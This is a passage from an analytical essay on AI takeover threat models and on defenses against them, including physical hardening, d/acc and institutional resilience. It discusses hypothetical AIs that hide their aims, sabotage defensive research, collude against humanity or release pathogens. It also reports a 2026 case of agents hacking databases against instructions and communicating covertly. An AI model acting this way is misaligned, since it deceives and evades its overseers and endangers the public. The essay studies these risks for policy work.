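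Defenders of the claim generally take the second view. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, points out that people in the nineteenth century could have predicted flying machines without guessing how to build them. But on that view, an example's success should not count for much either. MIRI's essay mocks critics who once doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and notes that this objection became rarer after the AI system AlphaFold 2 succeeded. If that success makes the example more believable, failures elsewhere should make it less believable.

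### Would it wait until it was sure?

Yudkowsky's AI can be patient only if waiting is safe. An AI that expects to be deleted cannot safely wait. Otto and SammyDMartin add that an AI might also move early because it is overconfident, misjudges its situation, or wants something much smaller than control of the world. Such attempts would give defenders failed attacks to learn from, which Yudkowsky does not expect them to get.

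Partial defenses could still postpone an attack by a patient AI. If the AI expects to be almost sure of winning next year, v, the value it puts on holding back, is close to 1, and lowering its chance of winning now from 0.97 to 0.9 could be enough to make it wait. People would have to use the delay before the AI's abilities outgrew the defense.

### Diamond machines and the need for experiments

Yudkowsky's standard example of an unforeseen technology is molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects and machines molecule by molecule. He used the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for tiny, self-copying machines made of something like diamond. A computational physicist who posts as titotal investigated the idea in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023).

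The closest real research is diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which tries to build diamond-like structures by mechanically pushing reactive molecules into place. The Nanofactory Collaboration took it up in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its theorists designed a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, a tool has to bond to whatever it carries, so releasing it is difficult. In one set of simulations, the better version of the tool failed to deposit the atoms in four out of five attempts. A later paper reported success every time in a more advanced simulation, but titotal doubts that result. The tools could also fuse if they touched.

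Only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, worked on the project. It gave up on diamond after ten months, largely because the surface was so hard to image that the team could not have told whether an attempt had worked. The team later made a mechanical switch out of silicon atoms. titotal found no sign that anyone had placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond in this way, and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

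Kokotajlo replied under the post that the pace of human research wasn't the relevant question, and asked whether a million superintelligences could do the work in a few years. He put the chance of some kind of very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, but the chance of a diamond-like one at only 5%, and called these numbers wild guesses. Yudkowsky replied that he now mostly speaks of "covalently bonded" bacteria, after the strong bonds that hold diamond together, because "diamondoid" made people focus on the lack of a known way to build diamond structures. But another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that much of diamond's supposed advantage is that it is stiff enough to place atoms exactly. Softer machines would work more like living cells, with steps that sometimes fail and a constant need for repair.

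These estimates reflect a disagreement about how much the need for experiments would slow an AI down. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an AI can learn from much less data than humans but still needs some, and that nobody yet has the data needed to design a new kind of nanomachine. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that an AI would have to run physical tests, but expects them to be little hindrance to a mind that thinks at least 10,000 times faster than a human.

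Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. If, for illustration, laboratory work fills 45 of titotal's 60 years, thinking 10,000 times faster would cut the other 15 years to about 13 hours but leave the 45 unchanged. To finish in two years, the AI would also have to complete the laboratory work more than 22 times faster, either by designing more informative experiments or by running many at once. Better experiments might provide much of that speedup, but running many at once would require laboratories, equipment and labor.

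The two sides then argued about who would do the physical work. titotal thought that human laboratory staff would work at a human pace, and that an automated laboratory would take people several years to build. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could direct people's every movement, and that building the laboratory might take less than a year. But he was imagining a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants", and he agreed that working in secret would be considerably harder. titotal replied that somebody in such a nation would probably warn outsiders.

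That concession matters for the choice of defenses because an AI that uses a whole nation's laboratories is on a mixed route. It first has to win that nation's obedience, and societal defenses could stop it there. An AI with one unwitting helper has little need of politics, but it also gets few experiments. The case for going around society requires both few accomplices and fast development of new technology, and on present evidence each makes the other harder to achieve. The value of q is therefore probably low today. This conflict would disappear if robots ran most laboratories and factories, since an AI could then get many experiments by hacking.

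Nobody has worked out how quickly automation would advance technology. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. The group finds it plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly after automating AI research. It proposes choosing one technology, assuming a certain number and quality of AI workers, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. To address the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, it suggests starting with a billion AIs that only match top human experts. If those AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. Otherwise, the debate could turn to which extra abilities would make the difference.

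Such estimates can be useful long before anyone builds the technology. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose predictions that succeeded, and that including failed ones might make the record look worse. It knows of only one public study of the kind it wants, by Damon Binder, who found that an economy with abundant robot labor could double its solar power within weeks. That result supports the view that growth could be very fast, but only once the robots exist.

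### Danger without exotic technology

A hostile AI could still be dangerous even if the doubts about nanotechnology are right. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that heavily engineered bacteria could be just as deadly as diamond machines. This makes the threat easier to believe, but it also makes known defenses relevant again. Clean air, protective equipment and early detection are all meant for germs, including new ones, whereas nobody knows how to guard against an unknown machine.

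*Set Sail For Fail?* goes further and imagines an AI with no exotic abilities. This AI has no nanotechnology beyond what biology can already do and no radically new science to exploit. It can manipulate people no better than the most skilled human con artist, and it can improve itself only slightly. But it is fast, has a perfect memory and plans better than any human. The essay finds that these advantages are enough for plausible catastrophes. Holden Karnofsky likewise argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that the danger does not depend on superintelligence.

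The dangerous AI in Nintil's essay gets much of its power from its surroundings. It can rent computing power almost anonymously, and it can pass for a human because so many people deal with each other only through screens. The same AI would be severely constrained in seventeenth-century London. The essay therefore treats the odds of a fight between AI and humanity as something people can change, and suggests that making the world harder to take over might be more tractable than making every AI safe.

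## The case for hardening the physical world and spreading AI widely

Vitalik Buterin has a detailed plan for making the world harder to take over, which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It assumes that an AI with superhuman tools would probably not be the only one to have them. If factories can build a million robots a month, cities can also install air filters, and programmers can repair software. Buterin grants that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but he expects its opponents to improve too.

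### Defensive acceleration

Buterin introduced the idea in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a picture from that essay of a person at a fork in the road with a bear behind them. One road leads to a bright castle and the other to a dark one. Standing still is dangerous because the bear catches up, but so is running without checking where each road goes. He therefore wants people to speed up some technologies rather than all of them.

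Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, gives two tests for choosing defensive technologies. A technology should improve people's ability to defend themselves more than their ability to do harm, and it should spread power instead of concentrating it in a small elite. His models are democratic Switzerland and Zomia, a historically almost stateless highland region of Southeast Asia. A feudal lord's castle passes the first test, since it protects the people inside, but fails the second.

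The plan has always included some societal defenses. Buterin's examples of progress include open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air, but also Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. The summit that ended with the *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) covered both biological defense and "public epistemics", which is close to epistemic security.

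d/acc also doesn't call for building AI as fast as possible. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 percent. His 2025 essay proposed legal liability for people who develop, deploy or use AI. ChainCatcher reported in *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) that the essay also proposed a "soft pause" built into industrial hardware, which could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent. But he fears that handing AI to one powerful organization would create a world government nobody could escape.

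### Cutting transmission 18-fold

In July 2025 Buterin published a reply to *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo reposted the reply on the forum LessWrong with his own comments. Buterin accepts the scenario's very fast technological progress for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. In that ending, the AI releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities, waits until almost everyone has caught them, and then makes them lethal with a chemical spray.

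Buterin suggests three ways to slow such a pathogen. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut airborne transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so they can quarantine, could cut it by a factor of 3. Even a crude boost to the immune defenses of the airways could cut it by a further factor of 1.5. If the three effects are independent, they multiply to an 18-fold reduction. Buterin estimates "perhaps 10-20x" and argues that this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

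An outbreak shrinks if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Textbooks usually put the figure for measles at 12 to 18 in a population without immunity, although estimates from particular outbreaks vary more widely. An 18-fold reduction, the top of Buterin's range, would lower that to between 0.67 and 1.0, so the claim just about holds there, but a 10-fold reduction, the bottom of his range, would leave it too high, at 1.2 to 1.8.

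The result is also sensitive to how the measures combine and how many people use them:

| Assumption | Total reduction | People infected by each measles case |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures work fully and independently | 18-fold | 0.67–1.0 |
| Low end of Buterin's range | 10-fold | 1.2–1.8 |
| Air cleaning and quarantine both miss infections at home | 7.2-fold | 1.7–2.5 |
| Each measure covers 80% of encounters, independently | 7.3-fold | 1.6–2.5 |
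| The same 20% of encounters lack all three measures | 4.1-fold | 2.9–4.4 |

The third row shows the effect of overlap. Suppose 80 of every 100 infections happen in public buildings and 20 at home. Filters that prevent 75 of the 80 leave 25 infections, which is Buterin's fourfold reduction. Quarantine that prevents 67 of the 80 leaves 33, which is his threefold reduction. But the two measures mostly prevent the same infections, and neither prevents any at home. Together they leave about 21 infections, less than a fivefold reduction instead of a twelvefold one. The immune boost then raises the total reduction to 7.2-fold.

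Partial adoption has a similar effect. If 20 percent of encounters have no protection, transmission cannot fall below a fifth of its original level, even with perfect equipment everywhere else.

The defenses would still help. The first strain of Covid-19, at two or three new infections per case, would have died out under every assumption in the table. A disease that kept spreading would do so more slowly and infect fewer people. In a standard epidemic model, a pathogen that starts at 1.6 infections per case eventually reaches about 64 percent of the population, while one that starts at 12 reaches almost everyone. But an attacker designing its own pathogen could make it more contagious than measles, and Buterin's three factors are rough guesses.

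The factor of 3 from testing is the most doubtful against a new pathogen that causes no symptoms. PCR, the standard laboratory test, detects only genetic sequences that scientists already know, so it would miss such a pathogen. Buterin proposes equipment that continuously reads all the genetic material in the environment and flags unfamiliar viruses. He thinks it would catch even an attack with several pathogens and chemicals that are harmless until they combine. If the equipment failed and nobody knew to quarantine, the other two measures would give only a sixfold reduction.

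Buterin admits that these defenses do not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. He thinks neither would give an AI a sudden, clean victory. He still thinks a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, but he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

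In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI is in this position by 2030, because it can keep what it has by holding back. But to prevent the takeover, people would need the defenses earlier, while they could still refuse what the AI wanted.

### Software and persuasion

In his reply, Buterin argues that defenders can eventually do much better than patch flaws as people find them, contrary to a common view even among security professionals. Attackers would find many flaws while only they had a superhuman bug-finding AI, but once such tools were widely available, software developers could run them before releasing a program. Some bugs would remain because human intentions are hard to specify and companies tolerate flaws where security isn't critical, but he thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive.

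Buterin's evidence is that software written with the best security techniques has had fewer flaws per thousand lines of code over time. This trend comes from a survey by an AI research tool, which is weak evidence for such a large claim. His argument for keeping critical programs small and isolated is stronger. If careful work leaves one serious flaw per 100,000 lines, a system of 10 million lines would have about 100, and an attacker might need only one. A critical core of 10,000 lines would have about a one in ten chance of containing any. The hardware would also have to be trustworthy, so Buterin wants manufacturers to design chips that outsiders can verify.

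Buterin also uses the power of superintelligence as an argument for defense. *AI 2027* describes 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 2,400 times human speed. He argues that if they could not write secure code, superintelligence would be far weaker than the scenario assumes. But this shows only that secure code would be possible. In the scenario, the copies belong to the AI planning the takeover, which has no reason to secure the systems it wants to break into.

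Buterin proposes defending against persuasion with a less centralized flow of information and a personal AI that runs on each person's own device and is loyal to them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that scans messages for scams and rumors. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have the help of an analyst that is only slightly less capable. Getting such an analyst to everyone within a few years would be very difficult, but Buterin thinks politicians, civil servants and key company staff matter most. Many of those he knows already consult several AIs before making decisions.

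### What physical defenses depend on

Buterin says that his countermeasures, especially those meant to protect whole populations, require three conditions:

1. Local authorities run physical security, including biological and anti-drone defenses, and the hostile AI does not control them all.
2. The AI cannot hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them at once.
3. The AI does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to work on defense.

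Only the second condition is mainly technical. The first depends on institutions. Some countries have a strong national police command and others have local forces, and Buterin expects governments to redesign both as AI changes security work. They might all buy their systems from one company, such as the data-analysis firm Palantir, or combine locally developed and open-source technology. The third depends on what people believe. An AI could meet no resistance if it convinced them that defenses were unnecessary, or that anyone building their own was a criminal.

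Physical defense therefore needs societal defense. If each of the three conditions independently holds with probability 0.7, all three hold with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34. If better institutions and epistemic security raise the probabilities of the first and third to 0.9, the combined probability rises to 0.57, and the same filters and sensors become about two thirds more valuable. Independence is a generous assumption, because an AI that controls public information could also persuade governments to centralize their security.

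Even if all three conditions hold, the defenses may not be enough. Kokotajlo agrees that they could prevent a sudden, total victory, and he expects real events to be messier than his scenario. But he argues that a country could survive the first attack and then lose the war. In his example, France's power grid and networks can resist superintelligent hacking, but France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the combined factories of America and China.

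Lukas Finnveden, another AI risk researcher in the discussion, doubts that local American police forces with their own AIs could resist the national military. He suggests applying Buterin's principle inside the armed forces, with AI systems from different companies running different units. Kokotajlo answers that the government in *AI 2027* would not accept the delay. It already trusts OpenBrain's AI, which is also very good at lobbying.

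### Who would build the defenses?

Buterin thinks *AI 2027* contradicts itself because its AIs gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that anyone with such medicine should also be able to make a wearable device that prints and injects protection against a new infection. Kokotajlo sees no contradiction, because the AIs that develop the cures are also planning the takeover. By 2028, they and their companies have bought, absorbed or crushed most of their competitors. They could develop everything people ask for except the devices that would stop them. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of an AI inventing a filter that stops every virus except its own.

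Tom Davidson, a researcher who is more hopeful about d/acc, thinks such sabotage would be risky for the AI. Suppose OpenBrain's employees ask their AI for its 50 best ideas for defensive technology and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI leaves out an excellent idea that the humans found, it reveals that it is holding back, and the company can train it not to.

Kokotajlo replies by comparing the AI to OpenAI. The public does not want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, and experts could easily list reforms to prevent that. But OpenAI can adopt some popular reforms and ignore the ones that would limit it most, because there is no consensus that this proves bad intent. An AI could handle its company's employees the same way. Finnveden thinks the analogy understates the employees' power. If a company's whole staff demanded defensive technology from its AI, the pressure would resemble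 the US government and most of civil society pressing OpenAI together. Kokotajlo accepts this, but he had imagined a company whose leaders trust the AI while a few junior employees worry.

By the end of the exchange, they disagree mainly about whether people would suspect the AI early enough. Davidson's test is inexpensive, and a company could run it before it had any reason to suspect the AI. The test would catch only ideas that human experts can think of themselves, but those include most of what Buterin proposes, since air filters and ultraviolet lamps already exist.

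Eliezer Yudkowsky, who commented before reading Buterin's reply, doubts that people would build the defenses even if nobody sabotaged them. He asks why, if defensive AI reliably stayed ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the psychosis that some develop while using chatbots. He adds that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in fast defenses. These examples are evidence of what governments and companies choose to do, not of what is technically possible. They count against Buterin's hope that protection would spread quickly once it became cheap, though equipment that a building owner can install alone needs less political will than a ban.

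### The need for a trustworthy rival

Both the personal analyst and the secure software in Buterin's plan require an AI that is not part of the takeover attempt and is nearly as capable as the strongest one. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether such an AI would exist. Kokotajlo fears that even a friendly AI would lose if it were six months behind, because the leading AI could sabotage its defenses or find a strategy it had not considered. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of one another during the period of fastest progress. But at least one of them would also have to produce an AI with trustworthy goals, and he expects the extra work to put that company more than three months behind.

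Davidson thinks a six-month lag is tolerable because building things takes years. If both sides need three years to build factories and install equipment, a defender who starts six months late has done five sixths of the work when the attacker finishes. This argument is convincing for filters and hardened power stations, but less so for software, where a capable attacker might exploit an advantage within hours.

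Buterin raised the same problem in his interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay constant, but if the growth rate rises, the leader pulls away. For example, an AI whose capability doubles every three months is always four times as capable as a rival six months behind. If both speed up to one doubling a month, the same six-month lag eventually becomes a 64-fold difference. Buterin's worst case is a sudden discovery, perhaps in nanotechnology or algorithms, that lets one AI find all the later improvements first.

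Having several close competitors does not guarantee that one of them will build a trustworthy AI. Suppose four companies are equally advanced and each has a 0.2 chance of building an AI with trustworthy goals. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59. If a shared flaw in their methods decides the outcome for all four, the probability stays at 0.2. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that even hundreds of leading companies would probably train their AIs with similar methods and data. People would also have to recognize the trustworthy AI. Kokotajlo notes that American leaders would not trust an analyst from a Chinese company, and in his scenario their distrust would be justified.

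Despite this uncertainty, Buterin opposes letting a well-meaning company race ahead. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticizes a plan that Scott Alexander, a contributor to *AI 2027*, wants to keep as an option. Responsible AI companies would go as fast as they can, build a lead, and use it to work on safety before less careful companies catch up. Buterin objects that this amounts to openly seeking dominance, since each developer thinks it is the good one. If the leading company's AI turns out to have hidden aims, the company's lead prevents anyone else from resisting.

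Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that relying on one dominant AI is dangerous, and that opposing open-source AI in general becomes riskier if defense depends on several capable developers. But he thinks attackers have the advantage over defenders in AI, and he prefers international control of AI development. The two are closer on policy than their argument suggests, since Buterin also wants a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

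### Would rival AIs side with people or with each other?

Finnveden, like Yudkowsky, expects that several powerful AIs, none of which shared human goals, would join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asks why they would not make deals with people instead. A single AI that defected to the human side could expose all the others. Humans can also offer contracts under a legal system they intend to uphold, while AIs planning a coup would have to trust partners they knew to be liars.

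The size of the offer matters. One commenter imagined three AIs that could take over together and share the universe's reachable resources equally, and a human offer of 80 percent to whichever one helped defeat the other two. Suppose an AI gives the joint takeover a 0.6 chance of working. Its expected share is then 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, so the human offer is better if the AI thinks there is more than a 0.25 chance that people would keep their promise. An AI that cares little about resources beyond a certain amount would accept a much smaller offer. Davidson adds that a few people could make that offer without the agreement of all humanity.

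Finnveden supports offering deals but does not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thinks it is less than 50 percent likely that people would credibly promise a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would save them. Such a promise would also be a large loss. A few individuals could transfer money, but they could not easily give an AI lasting legal rights. The AIs might not need to trust one another if they could arrange for each to keep some power after the takeover. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence or trust any tool it gave them for checking its promises.

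Davidson concedes that very capable AIs would eventually become good enough at making deals, while humans might not. He still thinks a defecting AI could give people evidence they can understand, such as proof that another AI had tried to copy itself out of its data center. Finnveden fears that once AIs are capable enough, humans would no longer be able to tell which one was lying. Bargaining is therefore most promising before AIs far surpass human experts. It also depends on courts and governments whose promises the AIs believe, so this is another way Buterin's plan relies on institutions.

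### Ramez Naam's case for many AIs

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, favors wide access more strongly than Buterin does. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) compares a world with many competing AIs to a world with a single AI, whose builders happened to be both the most trustworthy and the first to succeed. He acknowledges that a world with many AIs would have accidents and malicious use, but argues that plural societies have been more resilient and freer than centralized ones. He thinks anyone who claims AI is an exception should have to provide extremely strong evidence rather than hypothetical dangers.

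In a November interview in *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) compares AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that presses could spread serious evils and that the Church had to control them fully. Naam thinks the pope was right to fear for the Church, but not for the world. Naam's family lived under a dictatorship in Egypt, and he fears concentrated power more than dispersed power.

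Naam's practical argument is that hospitals, utilities and small companies can protect their own systems only if they have capable AI themselves. He expects software to favor defense eventually, but he expects attacks to get worse first because attackers adopt new tools faster. He notes that many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into ignoring their safeguards, so keeping models closed does not stop attackers from using them. He considers several competing companies much safer than one, with openly released models as a further protection, and he wants developers to use their AIs to check one another's. Those checks would fail if the AIs colluded, as Finnveden fears.

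Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". "By itself" is a high bar, because an AI that still needs laboratories, accomplices or a compliant government might not meet it. In the route model, this condition roughly corresponds to a high q. Each additional capable AI can make an attack harder if the attack has to overcome many other well-equipped parties, but wide access would multiply the danger if one model could destroy humanity alone. If 100 developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of producing such a model and losing control of it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

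## The case that power runs through institutions

Buterin's defenses work only if the public still wants protection and a hostile AI does not control the local authorities. Other researchers focus on institutions for two reasons. Some doubt that an AI could bypass society, because they think a system has only the power that people and organizations let it have. Others accept that AI may become extremely capable, and fear that elections, courts and human soldiers will no longer restrain whoever or whatever controls it.

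### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue for the first view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control. They present this as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

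Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that it matters more than intelligence. The fear of losing control then has two steps: growing capability gives AI systems power, and powerful systems act against human interests. People who expect superintelligence usually treat the first step as nearly unstoppable and try to prevent the second by giving AI safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on preventing the first step instead. They accept that capabilities will probably grow indefinitely, but think people can keep capability from turning into dangerous power.

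Much of this would happen through ordinary caution. Suppose a company asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The company would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a system in charge of a factory. Organizations also learn from failures that testing missed. Epic, a health software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer.

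For systems already in use, the two authors recommend controls from other branches of engineering. A company can give software only the access its task requires, install circuit breakers that halt the software when it crosses a safety threshold, and make its actions reversible. They do not want a human to approve every decision, because the reviewer would start approving decisions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

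They also doubt that AI will do much better than people assisted by AI. They think speed, which lets machines beat humans at chess, matters in few other tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, the social route to takeover is much harder than *AI 2027* suggests, though officials might still help an AI if they wrongly believe it is in their interest.

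The essay leaves out military AI, which the authors say needs a separate analysis. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the essay to AI takeover. Armies already hold the kind of power that a hostile AI would want, and a government that fears losing a war may give AI some of that power without waiting for years of safe performance.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defenses placed outside AI models, where an attack would do its damage. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether the email is for marketing or fraud. A mail filter, a browser that blocks malicious sites and an operating system that refuses unauthorized access can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. The same measures would hinder an AI acting on its own. Their list of protections therefore includes hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity as well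 as societal defenses.

They group measures for resilience into four categories. Three should help however AI develops:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets
- building technical knowledge, for example through research funding and more expertise in government
- preparing for particular dangers, for example with early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers

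The fourth category includes releasing models openly, promoting competition and dividing oversight among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor favor these measures but acknowledge that they could make a superintelligence harder to control.

On policy, they mainly oppose limiting who can have powerful AI, an approach they call nonproliferation. In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls could rely on enriched uranium, which is hard to make or replace, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and they think openly released models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. One discovery that made training much cheaper could undo the restrictions, and a society that had relied on them would have few other protections.

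The reply also gives three marks of an "extraordinary" government intervention: it restricts activity because of expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. A worldwide halt to AI development, as MIRI proposes, would have at least the first two. Legislatures could avoid the third by debating and ratifying the treaty.

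Kapoor and Narayanan offer cybersecurity as a precedent. Programs that search software for flaws have far outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Governments did not ban them, and they became standard tools for defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But the transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

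The two authors agree with the AI safety movement that governments prepare far too little for catastrophes, including pandemics. They disagree with its focus on extinction, which they think draws attention away from better-supported dangers. Their explanation for the neglect is also a problem for their plan to build resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals, utilities and companies, which the US federal government is bad at organizing. A president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, so restriction is tempting even if it works less well.

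### Avoidance, defense and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues (2024) develop this approach more systematically in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They assume that an AI capability has spread to some extent and ask how society could reduce the harm it does. They describe three kinds of response: avoidance makes harmful uses less likely, defense keeps a harmful use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

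One of their examples is election manipulation. A foreign government might want to spread fake recordings of a candidate a week before the vote. The threat of sanctions might deter it, and identity checks could make thousands of false accounts too expensive to open. If it goes ahead anyway, news organizations can authenticate recordings and warn voters, so fewer people believe the fakes. If the fakes still decide the result, a court can order a new election.

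The attack must get past every one of these layers to succeed, as with the three in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. Suppose, for illustration, that it gets past avoidance with probability 0.5, past defense with probability 0.4, and past remedy with probability 0.5. It then has a 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance of deciding who governs. If the winner can replace the judges before they rule, the remedy is certain to fail and the chance doubles to 0.2.

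The last case is the important one for takeover, because lasting control by definition cannot be undone. A remedy can help only while some institution is still independent enough to apply it, so most of the protection against takeover has to come from avoidance and defense.

### If capability turns quickly into power

Narayanan and Kapoor's view fails if a capable AI can gain power faster than institutions can respond. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a forum post replying to them, argues that intelligence has always accompanied power over the environment. The most powerful people hire the cleverest, though they may not be the cleverest themselves, and an AI could likewise hire people and other AIs.

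The post also objects to comparing AI with people who use AI. Any improvement in AI also improves the human team, so the claim that AI will not surpass the team is almost true by definition. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, he maintained for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to the post, the human no longer added anything. The same could happen in tasks where speed is not the main limit. People had reached about 40 percent accuracy at predicting protein structures before AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

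These examples are good evidence that AI can surpass humans at difficult mental work, but weaker evidence about power, because neither a chess program nor AlphaFold gained control of anything. The stronger objection is that slow adoption limits only the power people hand over, not the power an AI takes for itself, for example by breaking into a computer.

Kapoor and Narayanan conceded much of this in 2026, when they wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. That process is the basis of their case for slow economic change, but their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability. The same distinction applies to an AI that attacks on its own behalf, since it would not need to earn a company's trust before exploiting a flaw in that company's software.

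An incident in 2026 showed how this can happen on a small scale. Agents built by OpenAI hacked into outside databases in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, against their instructions, and used message boards to communicate covertly. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but notes that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. However, access to some databases is far from lasting control, and the argument is about whether an AI could get from one to the other.

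Deceptive alignment is a related problem because an AI that hides its aims would pass the trials that stop the clumsy paperclip robot. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a system's internals, and that as AI gets better at deceiving, it also gets better at detecting deception. Their reply holds only if the detectors keep pace and are independent of the system they test. In *AI 2027*, the evidence against Agent-4 was too circumstantial to persuade the committee.

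The two authors answer the general objection by saying that governments should pursue the fourth category of resilience cautiously and become more ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. That is sensible for measures that a government can reverse, such as by merging regulators again or changing competition law. But a government cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Changing course also requires early enough warning, and the authors themselves say the US government struggles to pass even the transparency rules that both sides support.

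### When states and firms no longer need people

A society could lose control of its future even if no AI hacked anything or planned a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and protest. They also serve people because they need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could weaken both kinds of influence through a series of individually reasonable decisions:

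1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work, including management and government work.
2. Companies and states that keep using people fall behind competitors that do not, so most of them switch.
3. People's share of income falls, and with it their influence as workers and consumers. States come to depend on revenue from AI instead of from wages.
4. Governments have less reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content, and less to fear if they refuse to cooperate.
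5. The changes reinforce each other. Wealth from AI pays for lobbying and shapes what people read and watch, which leads to laws and habits that favor still more use of AI.

Where a state gets its money affects how easily it can ignore its citizens. If households provide 80 percent of a government's revenue, a tax revolt by half of them costs it 40 percent of its income. If they provide 10 percent, the same revolt costs it 5 percent. Citizens have the same legal rights in both cases, but in the second the government can ignore them. States that depend on oil revenue already show some of this pattern.

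Giving each AI system safe goals would not be enough to prevent this. Every system could do what its owner wanted, while competitive pressure led owners to want things that left most people with less influence. Kulveit and his co-authors propose measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government, so that the decline is visible. They also suggest limiting or taxing the use of AI where it displaces human influence, and making democratic institutions faster and more responsive. They call for research into keeping a whole society, rather than a single AI, aligned with human interests.

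Competition makes the second of these proposals hard to carry out. A country that taxes its AI heavily may lose industry to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in command of its army may fear losing a war. Such limits are likely to last only if the main competitors adopt them together. Still, gradual change gives institutions time to notice a problem and correct it, which a sudden attack would not. But each year of delay could also weaken the voters and workers who would have to demand the correction.

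Clean air and guarded power stations would do nothing here, since nobody is attacking them. The relevant defenses are almost entirely societal.

### Coups that need few people

AI could also let a small group of humans seize power, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Would-be dictators have always needed help from many people, who could refuse. *Liberty by design*, an online text on the same danger, points out that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under direct orders, and that employees can refuse illegal tasks or alert the public. A fully automated army or agency would lack these restraints.

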